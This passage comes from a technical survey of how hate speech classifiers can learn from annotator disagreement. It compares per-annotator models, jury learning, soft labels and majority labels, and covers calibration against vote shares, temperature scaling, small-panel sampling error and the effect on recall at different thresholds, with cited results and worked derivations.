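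In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) propose a classifier with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. All the heads share one BERT encoder, which turns the comment into numbers. A comment's labels train the shared encoder and the heads for the annotators who labelled it. For a new comment, each head predicts a label, and the classifier outputs the majority label.

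Training a separate head for each annotator avoids a source of noise in majority labels. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different panels, the majority may call one hateful and the other not, even if each annotator is consistent. Separate heads can learn each annotator's pattern of judgments.

The researchers tested the method on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts labelled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. The method had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for training on majority labels. Precision rose from 49.5 to 59.0, but recall fell from 68.8 to 60.0. Training a separate BERT for each annotator gave an F1 of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled few posts.

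The variance of the heads' votes also estimates uncertainty. It correlated with annotators' actual disagreement more strongly than the majority-trained classifier's softmax probabilities did. However, another model that predicted the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. That model needs only the vote shares, so this result does not show that annotators' identities are necessary. Davani and colleagues did not compare their method with soft-label training.

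In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues instead build a profile of each annotator from that person's past labels and give it to the classifier along with the text. They report improvements on the rarer class and on disputed posts. In their test set of Reddit posts about women, annotators had disagreed about all 102 posts that counted as misogynistic, the class the classifier was supposed to find.

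### Choosing whose votes count

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a classifier that predicts a 40–60 split gives a developer little basis for a decision, because the prediction does not show who disagrees or why.

Their system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and returns the median of those averages. The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women.

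The researchers used the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which people rated comments from 0 to 4. The average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, 0.81 for a version of their model given only each annotator's groups, and 0.61 for the full model. For Black annotators, the full model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65. Soft labels alone would not close this gap, because a classifier trained on them still predicts the same score for every annotator of a comment.

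Sixteen content moderators then designed juries, which on average included 2.9 times as many non-White people as the original annotator pool. These juries changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better, since the moderators' own choices defined the standard.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses one model to predict which groups a comment targets, and therefore whose ratings are relevant. A second model takes the comment and a short description of an annotator and predicts that person's rating. Together they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

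On the same survey data, this reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Descriptions of the annotators also reduced the error, from 1.16 to 0.78, in predicting the variance of all the ratings a comment received. But some of this improvement comes from telling the model who rated each comment, information the ordinary classifier did not have. The first model is also unreliable, identifying exactly the right groups in 58 of 100 hand-checked comments. A mistake at that stage means predicting ratings for the wrong people.

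Group membership alone is a poor guide to individual opinions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added layers for gender, age, education and sexual orientation to a classifier with one head per annotator. With 5,002 annotators from the same survey, these layers did not significantly improve the classifier, and randomly assigned groups worked just as well. This is consistent with the other two studies, because a person's group can be informative when nothing else is known about them but add little to a model that has already learned from that person's labels.

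Detailed profiles can also make annotators identifiable. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts about each person (race, social media use, and whether they think toxic posts are a problem) worked as well as the full set of demographic questions. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its simulated jury.

### Three classifiers on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT classifiers on HateXplain, one with majority labels, one with soft labels and one with per-annotator heads, each for three passes over the data. The per-annotator version had 106 heads, one for each annotator who labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged the heads' probabilities to make a prediction. "Boundary posts" are those on which annotators disagreed only over whether a post was hate speech or offensive.

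| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, boundary posts | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Average confidence on boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

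With either majority or soft labels, accuracy was about 22 percentage points lower on disputed posts than on unanimous ones, and with per-annotator heads it was 28 points lower. The small differences between majority and soft labels on disputed posts were not statistically significant. Only confidence improved clearly, which the researchers describe as better calibration.

Lower confidence on errors does not establish better calibration. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.71 and 71 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its 29 errors have an average confidence of 0.71. A classifier that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.40 would have lower confidence on its errors, but would be badly underconfident if 69% of its predictions were right. Calibration also depends on the confidence of correct predictions, which Muhumuza and colleagues do not report. They do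 not report an ECE or Brier score either.

The published figures allow a rough check for overconfidence on boundary posts. If the majority-trained classifier's average confidence on these posts equalled its accuracy, its correct predictions would have an average confidence of only 0.52, far below the 0.71 on its errors. That is unlikely, since classifiers are usually at least as confident when they are right as when they are wrong. The soft-trained classifier would need 0.58, also below the confidence on its errors, so both were probably overconfident on these posts. The per-annotator classifier would need 0.60, which is plausible.

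Even an ideal classifier would appear overconfident on posts selected because annotators disagreed. Suppose 70% of people would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. A panel of three has a "hate speech" majority with probability 0.784, so that is the correct confidence. If the panel splits, however, the probability of a "hate speech" majority is

3r²(1 − r) / [3r²(1 − r) + 3r(1 − r)²] = r

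which is 0.70 here. If the panel is unanimous, the probability is 0.93. A classifier that knew exactly how the population would vote would thus be 23 points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones.

This is close to the gap that Muhumuza and colleagues found with majority and soft labels. HateXplain mixes many kinds of posts, so the example does not show how much of the real gap comes from small panels. But some of it must, and no training method could remove that part. An equal gap with both kinds of label is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned nothing about disagreement from soft labels.

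Another possible cause of the poor result for per-annotator heads is a shortage of training labels. HateXplain's training posts provide an average of at most about 435 labels per head, compared with about 4,800 per annotator in the Gab Hate Corpus. Averaging the heads also lowers confidence wherever they disagree, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that it can mask minority views that individual heads have learned.

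### Changing the annotation instead

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem must be fixed through annotation design, because none of the three training methods recovered accuracy on boundary posts. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it covers only one dataset and one type of model. They also couldn't test jury learning, because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators.

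They propose replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary, but they did not collect any labels to test this. The Instagram cyberbullying dataset gives the prediction little support, since its annotators used severity levels and rarely all chose the same one. However, neighbouring ratings are a milder disagreement than opposite labels, and annotators might agree more on a different set of posts.

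Röttger and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that annotation design matters, because random assignment isolates the effect of the instructions. But their detailed guidelines produced agreement by having all annotators apply the same view. Muhumuza and colleagues want annotation to preserve minority values, which requires nearly the opposite design. More votes per comment would help in either case, because the majority of a larger panel is more likely to match most people's view.

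The researchers also recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. This could help with cases like comment 1, where a random panel dilutes the target group's view. It would also expose those annotators to more abuse, and the researchers ask for fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

### Replies in defence of vote shares

Soft-label training can be used without knowing who cast each vote, which gives it a practical advantage over models of individual annotators. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report no annotator demographics. When Yin and colleagues began their experiments, they found only two datasets with enough information about individual annotators. Even when a dataset identifies its annotators, a model can learn little about someone who labelled only 20 comments.

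A vote share also records disagreement when nobody can say who is right. In the example of the two groups, 0.50 does not show that the groups conflict over comment 1, but a majority label would hide the disagreement completely. A platform with a written policy could use the score to send both comments to a trained reviewer, who could apply the rules or ask members of group A. The 2025 LeWiDi competition included both predicting vote shares and predicting individual labels, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe as complementary tasks.

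In practice, annotators' identities may add little when the goal is to predict how a fixed panel will vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* compared majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator heads using the same three annotators for every comment in a dialect, which favours modelling annotators individually. Macro F1 was almost the same for all three methods, between 0.751 and 0.755. The average Manhattan distance from the votes was 0.508 for majority labels, 0.486 for soft labels and 0.470 for the heads. Some of the heads' small advantage may come from the metric, which can reward scores closer to 0 or 1 than the true vote share.

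Classifiers trained on soft labels were better at identifying contested comments in all eight comparisons by F1, partly because they marked more comments as contested. By AUC, they did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Predicting each person's vote is more useful when a platform wants to give some people's views more weight. If it weights everyone equally, averaging the predicted votes only produces another estimate of the vote share.

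## What calibration is measured against, and how many votes it takes

Suppose 100 comments each received two votes for "hateful" and one against, and a classifier gives each a score of 0.67. Its accuracy is 1.00 because it flags every comment and every majority label is "hateful". Its ECE is 0.33 against majority labels, because its confidence is only 0.67, but zero against vote shares. A classifier that gave every comment 0.99 would have an ECE of 0.01 against majority labels and 0.32 against vote shares.

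| Score for all 100 comments | ECE against majority labels | Error against vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Advocates of soft labels think a classifier's score should match the share of annotators who chose the label, so 0.67 is the perfect score when the vote share is 0.67. Someone who expects one correct label per comment would call the same score far too cautious. The choice of reference can change which training method scores better. Kohli scored the same language inference classifiers against both references. To compare them with vote shares, Kohli grouped examples by the probability predicted for a label, then compared each group's average prediction with its average vote share.

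| Training labels | ECE against majority labels | Calibration error against vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Majority labels with label smoothing (ε = 0.3) | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Vote shares | 0.098 | 0.031 |

The majority-trained classifier's error is slightly more than a third of the vote-trained classifier's in the first column and almost three times as large in the second.

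### The objection to majority labels

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, start from a requirement: a classifier that predicts exactly how people would label an example should count as perfectly calibrated. For every example *x* and label *k*, this means

Pr(Y = k | x) = pₖ(x)

where Y is the label that a randomly chosen person would give and pₖ is the classifier's probability. ECE against majority labels does not meet the requirement. As in the opening example, the ideal classifier could reduce its ECE only by overstating how much people agree.

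The researchers showed this on about 1,500 language inference examples with 100 votes each, using the vote shares as the ideal classifier's predictions. In the table, distance from the vote shares is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | The vote shares themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
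| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average error in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |

The vote shares are worse calibrated than RoBERTa when measured by ECE. They are also worse on a variant of ECE that checks each label separately, scoring 16% compared with 10% for RoBERTa.

This dataset is close to a worst case, though, because its creators chose examples on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and because with 100 votes the majority label seldom depends on who voted. Most hate speech datasets use much smaller panels, so the objection is sound but the penalty is modest. If two thirds of a population would call a comment hateful, a panel of three has a hateful majority 74% of the time and a panel of five 79% of the time. A classifier that correctly predicts 0.67 for such comments then has an ECE of 0.07 with three votes and 0.12 with five. The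 ECE in the opening example was 0.33 because all 100 comments were chosen for having split two to one. With two labels and three independent votes, a classifier that predicted every population share exactly could not have an ECE above about 0.10.

### Decisions that need one answer

A platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up has a reason to prefer majority labels. Suppose its rule is to remove whatever most people consider hateful. If two-thirds of people are known to consider a comment hateful, the rule requires removal, but a score of 0.67 would make the decision look doubtful.

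Tao and colleagues, who favour vote shares, reply that the two references match wherever people agree. This is true, but a platform mostly needs help with comments on which people disagree. For systems that must predict the majority label, Tao and colleagues suggest calibrating to the votes first, then fitting a second temperature to majority labels.

If a written policy determines the correct label, the vote share and the majority label are only estimates of it. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) treats votes as noisy evidence about one correct label and examines whether the vote share is a good probability for it. If every annotator is right 70% of the time, the share of correct votes approaches 0.70 as the panel grows, while the majority is almost always right. The paper proves that in large panels, vote shares are calibrated only if annotators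 are almost never wrong.

Across 39 crowdsourced datasets, including Jigsaw's toxicity data, vote shares had an average ECE of 12.0%, mostly because they were underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 10.6%. Dawid–Skene probabilities tended to be overconfident, and averaging them with the vote shares before scaling reduced ECE to 8.5%.

Annotators' mistakes also distort the measurement of a classifier. Suppose they mark a harmless comment as hateful with probability *a* and a hateful one with probability *b*. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), if a share *m* of the comments with a given score is truly hateful, the expected share of "hateful" labels among them is

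a + (b − a)m

With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.8, a group of comments that is 90% hateful gets "hateful" labels only 73% of the time. A classifier that correctly scores these comments at 0.90 appears overconfident by 0.17. A larger test set does not remove this bias, nor does a majority vote generally. The formula assumes that annotators' error rates are unrelated to the classifier's score, which is doubtful for hate speech because borderline comments are hard for both people and classifiers to label.

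For a platform that enforces a policy, calibration is best checked against labels from reviewers trained in that policy, while a classifier that describes public opinion should be checked against vote shares. The majority label of three crowdworkers is a poor substitute for either, although it is often the only reference available in a published dataset.

### Temperatures fitted to majority labels

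Tao and colleagues prove that a temperature fitted to majority labels is too low for predicting votes. They consider disputed examples that all have the same majority label, which a share *q* of people would choose, and assume that the classifier also picks this label, with a confidence above *q*. If the temperature is fitted to majority labels, more confidence always reduces the loss on these examples, which pulls the temperature down. If it is fitted to vote shares, the loss falls as confidence drops towards *q*, which pulls the temperature up.

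With two labels, a short calculation gives a slightly more general result. Let mᵢ be the amount by which the majority label's logit exceeds the other logit on comment *i*, and let β be 1/T. The confidence in the majority label is then σ(βmᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slopes of the two losses with respect to β are

majority label: [σ(βmᵢ) − 1]mᵢ

vote share: [σ(βmᵢ) − qᵢ]mᵢ

and they differ by (1 − qᵢ)mᵢ at every temperature. Both losses are convex in β, so vote shares lead to a higher temperature whenever the sum of (1 − qᵢ)mᵢ over all comments is positive. Unanimous comments add nothing to the sum. The classifier therefore doesn't have to be overconfident. It only has to favour the majority label, on balance, when people disagree.

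For example, suppose a classifier makes every decision with a confidence of 0.95. On half of the comments, the annotators are unanimous and 90% of the classifier's decisions match their label. On the other half, the annotators disagree, and its decisions always match the majority label but only 70% of the votes. Overall, its decisions match 95% of the majority labels, so a temperature fitted to those labels stays at 1. They match only 80% of the votes, however, and lowering the confidence to 0.80 requires a temperature of 2.1.

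The proof also assumes that the majority label never varies from one panel to the next, but in panels of three it does. The majority would then match the classifier on only 78% of the disputed comments in this example, and the fitted confidence would be 0.84, much closer to the correct 0.80. Tao and colleagues saw the same pattern on images, where a temperature fitted to majority labels predicted the votes worse when each label was based on more votes. The bias is therefore probably smaller in hate speech datasets than in the ones they studied.

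A second proposition is that if the classifier's confidence is unrelated to how much people disagree, and the majority's share shrinks as disagreement grows, then the error on individual examples cannot fall as disagreement rises. Classifiers that become less confident on disputed comments would weaken this link. In the three cases the researchers plotted, the error rose steadily with disagreement.

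They then compared ways to calibrate a finished classifier. The table shows the results for RoBERTa-large on language inference. To compute ECE against votes, they drew one random vote per example as the outcome and averaged over 100 draws.

| Calibration method | Labels required | ECE against votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.8% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 10.6% |
| Dirichlet map | Majority labels | 11.6% |
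| Temperature scaling with smoothed labels | Majority labels | 4.2% |
| Temperature scaling | One vote per example | 2.8% |
| Dirichlet map | Full vote shares | 2.6% |

The Dirichlet map is more flexible than a single temperature, but when fitted to majority labels, which were the wrong labels for this purpose, it did worse in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. The smoothed-label method needs no votes because, in effect, it uses the classifier's uncertainty to estimate how much people disagree. It averages the probability that the classifier assigns to labels other than the majority label, then smooths every label by that amount before fitting the temperature.

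Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, Dirichlet maps fitted to full vote shares reduced ECE against votes by 55–87%, and the smoothed-label method reduced it by 9–77%. None of the four benchmarks is about hate speech. Two contain images of skin conditions with simulated annotators, and the 55%, 87% and 9% figures come from these. On the two benchmarks with real votes, the reductions were 71–84% for Dirichlet maps and 47–77% for the smoothed-label method. The 9% reduction was for a skin classifier whose uncertainty overstated the annotators' disagreement, so the smoothed-label method set a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to vote shares gave 2.68.

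### Missing the disputed comments

A constant score can be perfectly calibrated against votes, as it can against majority labels, and still be wrong about every comment. If 50 of the 100 comments in the opening example had received three votes for "hateful" and the other 50 only one, the average vote share would still be 0.67. A constant score of 0.67 would then be calibrated, but it would be 0.33 too low for the first 50 comments and 0.33 too high for the rest.

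Baan and colleagues found something similar when they applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa. Its ECE fell by almost four fifths, but its average distance from the vote shares fell by only about a sixth. The classifier made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer examples. On average, it went from too certain to too uncertain.

Kohli split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution and found the same limit for label smoothing. Smoothing the majority labels (ε = 0.3) reduced calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged, at 0.161 against 0.160. Training on vote shares improved both. Heavier smoothing (ε = 0.5) beat vote shares on the third of examples that divided people most, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but did worse on the clearest third, with 0.265 against 0.121.

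The most direct test for hate speech is by Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on 4,674 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, balanced between hateful and non-hateful, with an average of 3.12 votes per post. They then correlated the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of the votes. They also labeled the 40% of posts each classifier was least certain about as predicted to be disputed. Nearly every post without a unanimous vote counted as truly disputed.

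The comparison includes two common ways to estimate uncertainty without extra labels. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, and Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, with random parts of it switched off each time.

| Method | Correlation with vote entropy | Error in detecting disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 44.1% |
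| Majority labels with label smoothing | 0.046 | 48.0% |
| Majority labels with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.084 | 45.8% |
| Ensemble trained on majority labels | 0.073 | 42.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.375 | 37.4% |
| Random guessing | – | 50.2% |

Training on soft labels was the only method that produced more than a very weak correlation. The comparison had no temperature-scaled baseline, but scaling would not have changed the detection errors because there were only two labels. This is some of the best evidence that a hate speech classifier learns something from annotator votes that later calibration cannot supply.

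The detector is still weak in practice. Calling every post undisputed would give an error of 45.9%. Some of the correlation may come from the class of a post rather than its wording. If posts with a hateful majority are disputed more often than others, a classifier can do fairly well by being less certain about all of those posts.

Small panels make any detector of annotator disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose that for half of the posts, 10% of people would call each one hateful, and for the other half, 50% would. Panels of three would split on 27% of the first group and 75% of the second. Even a classifier that knew each post's group would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with the observed disagreement. The same problem affected the cyberbullying detector in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, which barely beat chance with five votes per comment.

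### The sampling error of a vote share

If a share *q* of people would call a comment hateful and *n* of them vote independently, the standard error of the observed vote share is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

The next table gives the result for *q* = 0.3, along with the probability that the whole panel agrees.

| Votes | Standard error | Probability of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% |
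| 10 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.10 | below 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | below 1% |

With three votes, the error is almost as large as the share itself, and more than a third of panels would show no disagreement. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Rare objections are especially easy to miss. If 10% of people find a comment hateful, 73% of three-person panels will include none of them.

The errors largely cancel across many comments. In a group of 500 such comments with three votes each, the average vote share has a standard error of about 0.01. Three votes per comment, or even one, can therefore show whether scores near 0.3 are calibrated, although they reveal little about any single comment. This assumes annotators are drawn at random for each comment. If the same few people label everything, adding comments does not average out their shared habits.

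Sampling error affects some metrics more than others. For a prediction *p* and an observed vote share q̂, the expected squared error is

E[(p − q̂)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

The second term, the noise floor that Bisharat and colleagues used, is the same for every classifier, so comparisons remain fair. Absolute distances, such as the Manhattan distance, have no such constant term. Baan and colleagues describe their measure, which is half the Manhattan distance, as a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score. But if 20% of people would call a comment hateful and only three people vote, a prediction of zero has a slightly lower expected distance from the vote share than the correct prediction of 0.20. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per example, which made this much less of a concern.

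Reliable comparisons between classifiers can take more votes per item than datasets usually provide. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates the best number of raters per item for a toxicity dataset at nine if the analysis does not track raters across items, and at 20 if it models groups of raters who work on the same batch. For DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the estimates range from 40 to 100.

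### Training with fewer votes

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested how much sampling error harms training. They simulated small panels by drawing votes from the full vote shares of the CIFAR-10H images, then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on soft labels, on one random vote per image in each pass over the data, or on each image's votes in a fixed cycle. The table gives the cross-entropy against the full vote shares on held-out images.

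| Votes per image | Soft labels | One random vote per pass | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Full vote shares | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With majority labels from the full set of votes, cross-entropy was 0.728, and label smoothing reduced it to 0.626. Soft labels from only five votes reduced it further, achieving about two thirds of the improvement that full vote shares gave. They did not reduce accuracy, which was 0.869 with full vote shares and 0.857 with majority labels.

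Training on single votes beat training on soft labels at every panel size in the sweep, possibly because a soft label from a small panel repeats the same sampling error in every training pass. But each comparison used only five random seeds, and no individual difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that differences of about 0.02 may be noise. On text, Kurniawan and colleagues found that neither approach was consistently better.

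The experiment does show that the votes must belong to the right images. When the researchers shuffled the vote shares among images, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. Resampling the votes also helped. When each image kept the same randomly drawn vote for 50 passes, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669, still below the figure for majority labels.

Kohli ran a similar experiment on the language inference examples and a smaller test on DICES, which has at least 58 votes per conversation. Kohli found that the number of votes needed depends on the metric. The table shows how much of the full vote set's improvement over majority labels remained with fewer votes.

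| Votes per example | Language inference, KL divergence | Language inference, entropy correlation | Chatbot safety, KL divergence | Chatbot safety, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most common label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking examples by disagreement also requires good estimates of the smaller shares. Kohli estimates that KL divergence needs about ten votes and entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold for other tasks.

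The classifier can still compensate for part of the sampling error. On language inference, the entropy of a three-vote sample correlated at 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes. A classifier trained on three votes per example reached a correlation of 0.57 on new examples, so it predicted disagreement better than a three-vote sample did.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide which version of the classifier to keep. Vote shares still had an advantage when different people supplied the training and test votes. With 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for testing, the entropy correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.42 for the best label smoothing.

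### Two to five votes per comment

For a hate speech dataset with two to five votes per comment, calibrating scores against votes is the most realistic goal. In Tao and colleagues' image experiment, about 250 examples were enough to fit a temperature to the votes. A hate speech project would probably need more examples if few of its comments are hateful, but it could spread its votes over many comments instead of collecting many for each.

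Judging by Kohli's two text datasets, training on small panels should also bring predictions closer to the vote shares, but the size of the gain is less certain. Kohli sampled at random from large pools of annotators. Actual hate speech panels may contain more careless votes, and different comments may go to quite different groups of people. Khurana and colleagues saw only a small improvement when they trained on a large hate speech collection with few votes per comment.

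A little smoothing can reduce the harm from very small panels. Kohli added a small constant α to each label's vote count before computing the shares:

qₖ = (cₖ + α) / (n + Kα)

where cₖ is the number of votes for label *k* and *K* the number of labels. With two labels and α = 1/2, a single vote becomes 0.75 and a unanimous vote of three becomes 0.875, while plain vote shares give 1.00 for both. In Kohli's three-label experiment, setting α to 1/K improved KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137 with ten votes per example, but made almost no difference with three. A constant of 1 was too much for three votes and worsened the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

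Identifying the comments that divide people is the hardest goal to reach with so few votes and the hardest to test. Baan and colleagues recommend collecting extra votes for at least a small test set. Twenty votes on each of 300 comments would take 6,000 labels, about a tenth of the number in HateXplain.

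## Does soft-label training catch more hate speech or less?

When most but not all annotators consider a comment hateful, soft-label training gives it a lower score than majority-label training does. Some hateful comments may then fall below the threshold, which would reduce recall. But soft labels also raise the scores of comments that only a minority considers hateful, so the net effect depends on the threshold and on which comments the classifier confuses. The few studies that allow a comparison found mostly small differences, in both directions.

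### Confusing disputed comments with harmless ones

Suppose a classifier cannot tell two kinds of comment apart. The first kind makes up 65% of the group, and 70% of people would call such a comment hateful. Only 5% of people would say so of the second kind. The classifier has to give all these comments the same score, and soft-label training leads to their average vote share:

0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.47

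At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of them. With three annotators per comment, the first kind gets a "hateful" majority 78.4% of the time and the second kind 0.7% of the time. Majority-label training therefore leads to a score of

0.65 × 0.784 + 0.35 × 0.007 = 0.51

and the classifier flags every comment. A difference of 0.04 in the score changes recall from 0 to 1. Accuracy rises only from 49% to 51%, because almost half of the flagged comments have a non-hateful majority.

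The difference comes entirely from split votes. A majority label turns a vote share of 2/3 into 1 and a vote share of 1/3 into 0, but leaves unanimous votes unchanged. For any group of comments that a classifier cannot tell apart,

majority-label score − soft-label score = (A − B) / 3

where A is the share of comments with two "hateful" votes out of three and B is the share with one. In the example, A is 29% and B is 17%. Soft labels lower the score when split votes mostly favour "hateful" and raise it when they mostly go the other way.

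| Comments the classifier cannot tell apart | Soft-label score | Majority-label score | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% with a vote share of 0.70, 35% with 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.51 | Only with majority labels |
| 65% with a vote share of 0.30, 35% with 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.49 | Only with soft labels |
| 30% with a vote share of 0.70, 70% with 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.24 | With neither |
| All with a vote share of 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | With both |

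In the second row, the classifier confuses mildly offensive comments with blatant hate speech, and soft labels increase recall. In the third row, hateful comments are too rare in the group for either score to reach 0.5. The effect also disappears if the classifier can recognise each comment's vote share *r*, because the probability of a "hateful" majority, 3r² − 2r³, is above 0.5 exactly when *r* is.

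With panels of three, ideal soft-label and majority-label classifiers can make different decisions only when the soft-label score is between about 0.44 and 0.56. The probability of a "hateful" majority is r × (3r − 2r²), and the factor in brackets is at most 1.125, its value at r = 0.75. The majority-label score is therefore at most 1.125 times the soft-label score, so it can reach 0.5 only if the soft-label score is at least 0.44. The same argument for "not hateful" gives the upper limit of 0.56. Larger panels widen the range, which approaches 0.25 to 0.75 as panels grow.

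Overconfidence alone does not change these decisions, because it moves scores away from 0.5 but not across it. Real classifiers can still differ more than the ideal ones, because they learn from limited data and may pick up different patterns.

Whether soft labels raise or lower scores in a real dataset depends partly on how common hate speech is. Where it is rare, comments with one "hateful" vote will probably outnumber those with two, so soft labels should raise scores on average. HateXplain is close to balanced if the hateful and offensive labels count as one positive class. Muhumuza and colleagues' counts for its test set imply 267 posts with two positive votes and one "normal" vote, and 278 with one positive vote and two "normal" votes. The two methods should therefore give almost equal average scores, although they could still differ on particular groups of posts.

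### Moving the threshold

Thresholds further from 0.5 produce larger differences. The table shows the vote share a comment needs to reach each threshold, assuming that the classifier can recognise vote shares and that the majority labels come from panels of three.

| Threshold | Vote share needed with soft labels | Vote share needed with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
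| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

If a platform switches to soft labels but keeps Talk's default threshold of 0.8, it stops flagging comments that between 71% and 80% of people consider hateful. Lowering the threshold to 0.71 would restore the earlier decisions. At a threshold of 0.2, the soft-trained classifier flags more comments, but most of the extra ones are comments that a majority considers non-hateful, so they would count as false alarms.

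In the example with two kinds of comment, lowering the threshold below 0.47 makes the soft-trained classifier flag the whole group, as the majority-trained one does at 0.5. A developer can use held-out comments to choose each classifier's threshold to meet a target for recall or for the number of false alarms. Any remaining difference in recall must then come from how the classifiers rank comments.

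Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold this way for a classifier trained on vote shares. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier flagged the same share of random Wikipedia comments as the annotators did, and its precision and recall were both 0.63. In 1,000 comments with about nine personal attacks, it would find five or six of the attacks and raise three or four false alarms.

At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier would have flagged fewer comments than the annotators did. Soft labels may not be the cause, because when attacks are rare, a well-calibrated classifier trained on either kind of label gives many of them scores below 0.5. The researchers did not report a matching threshold for majority labels, which would have allowed a comparison. They did find that training on vote shares improved the ranking of comments in all four combinations of model and text features, raising AUC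 against majority labels by 0.06 to 0.93 percentage points.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) shows that much of the difference between training methods can come from the threshold. The task is to find tweets that contain an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated part, and each tweet has five votes. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier trained on hard labels found 89.8% of the enthymemes but correctly classified only 48.9% of the other tweets. Its macro F1 was 0.627, compared with 0.671 for the classifier trained on soft labels. Tuning the hard-label classifier's threshold on separate tweets raised its macro F1 to 0.662, which removed about four fifths of the gap.

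In that experiment, as in the first example above, hard-label training produced the less conservative classifier. But it also used class weights, which raise the scores of the rarer class, so the high recall at 0.5 cannot be attributed to majority labels alone.

### An experiment on Measuring Hate Speech

Cai and Zafarani conclude the opposite about recall. They say soft labels, together with another component of their system, make a hate speech classifier "less overly conservative" and help it find more positive cases. Their evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time and measures the change.

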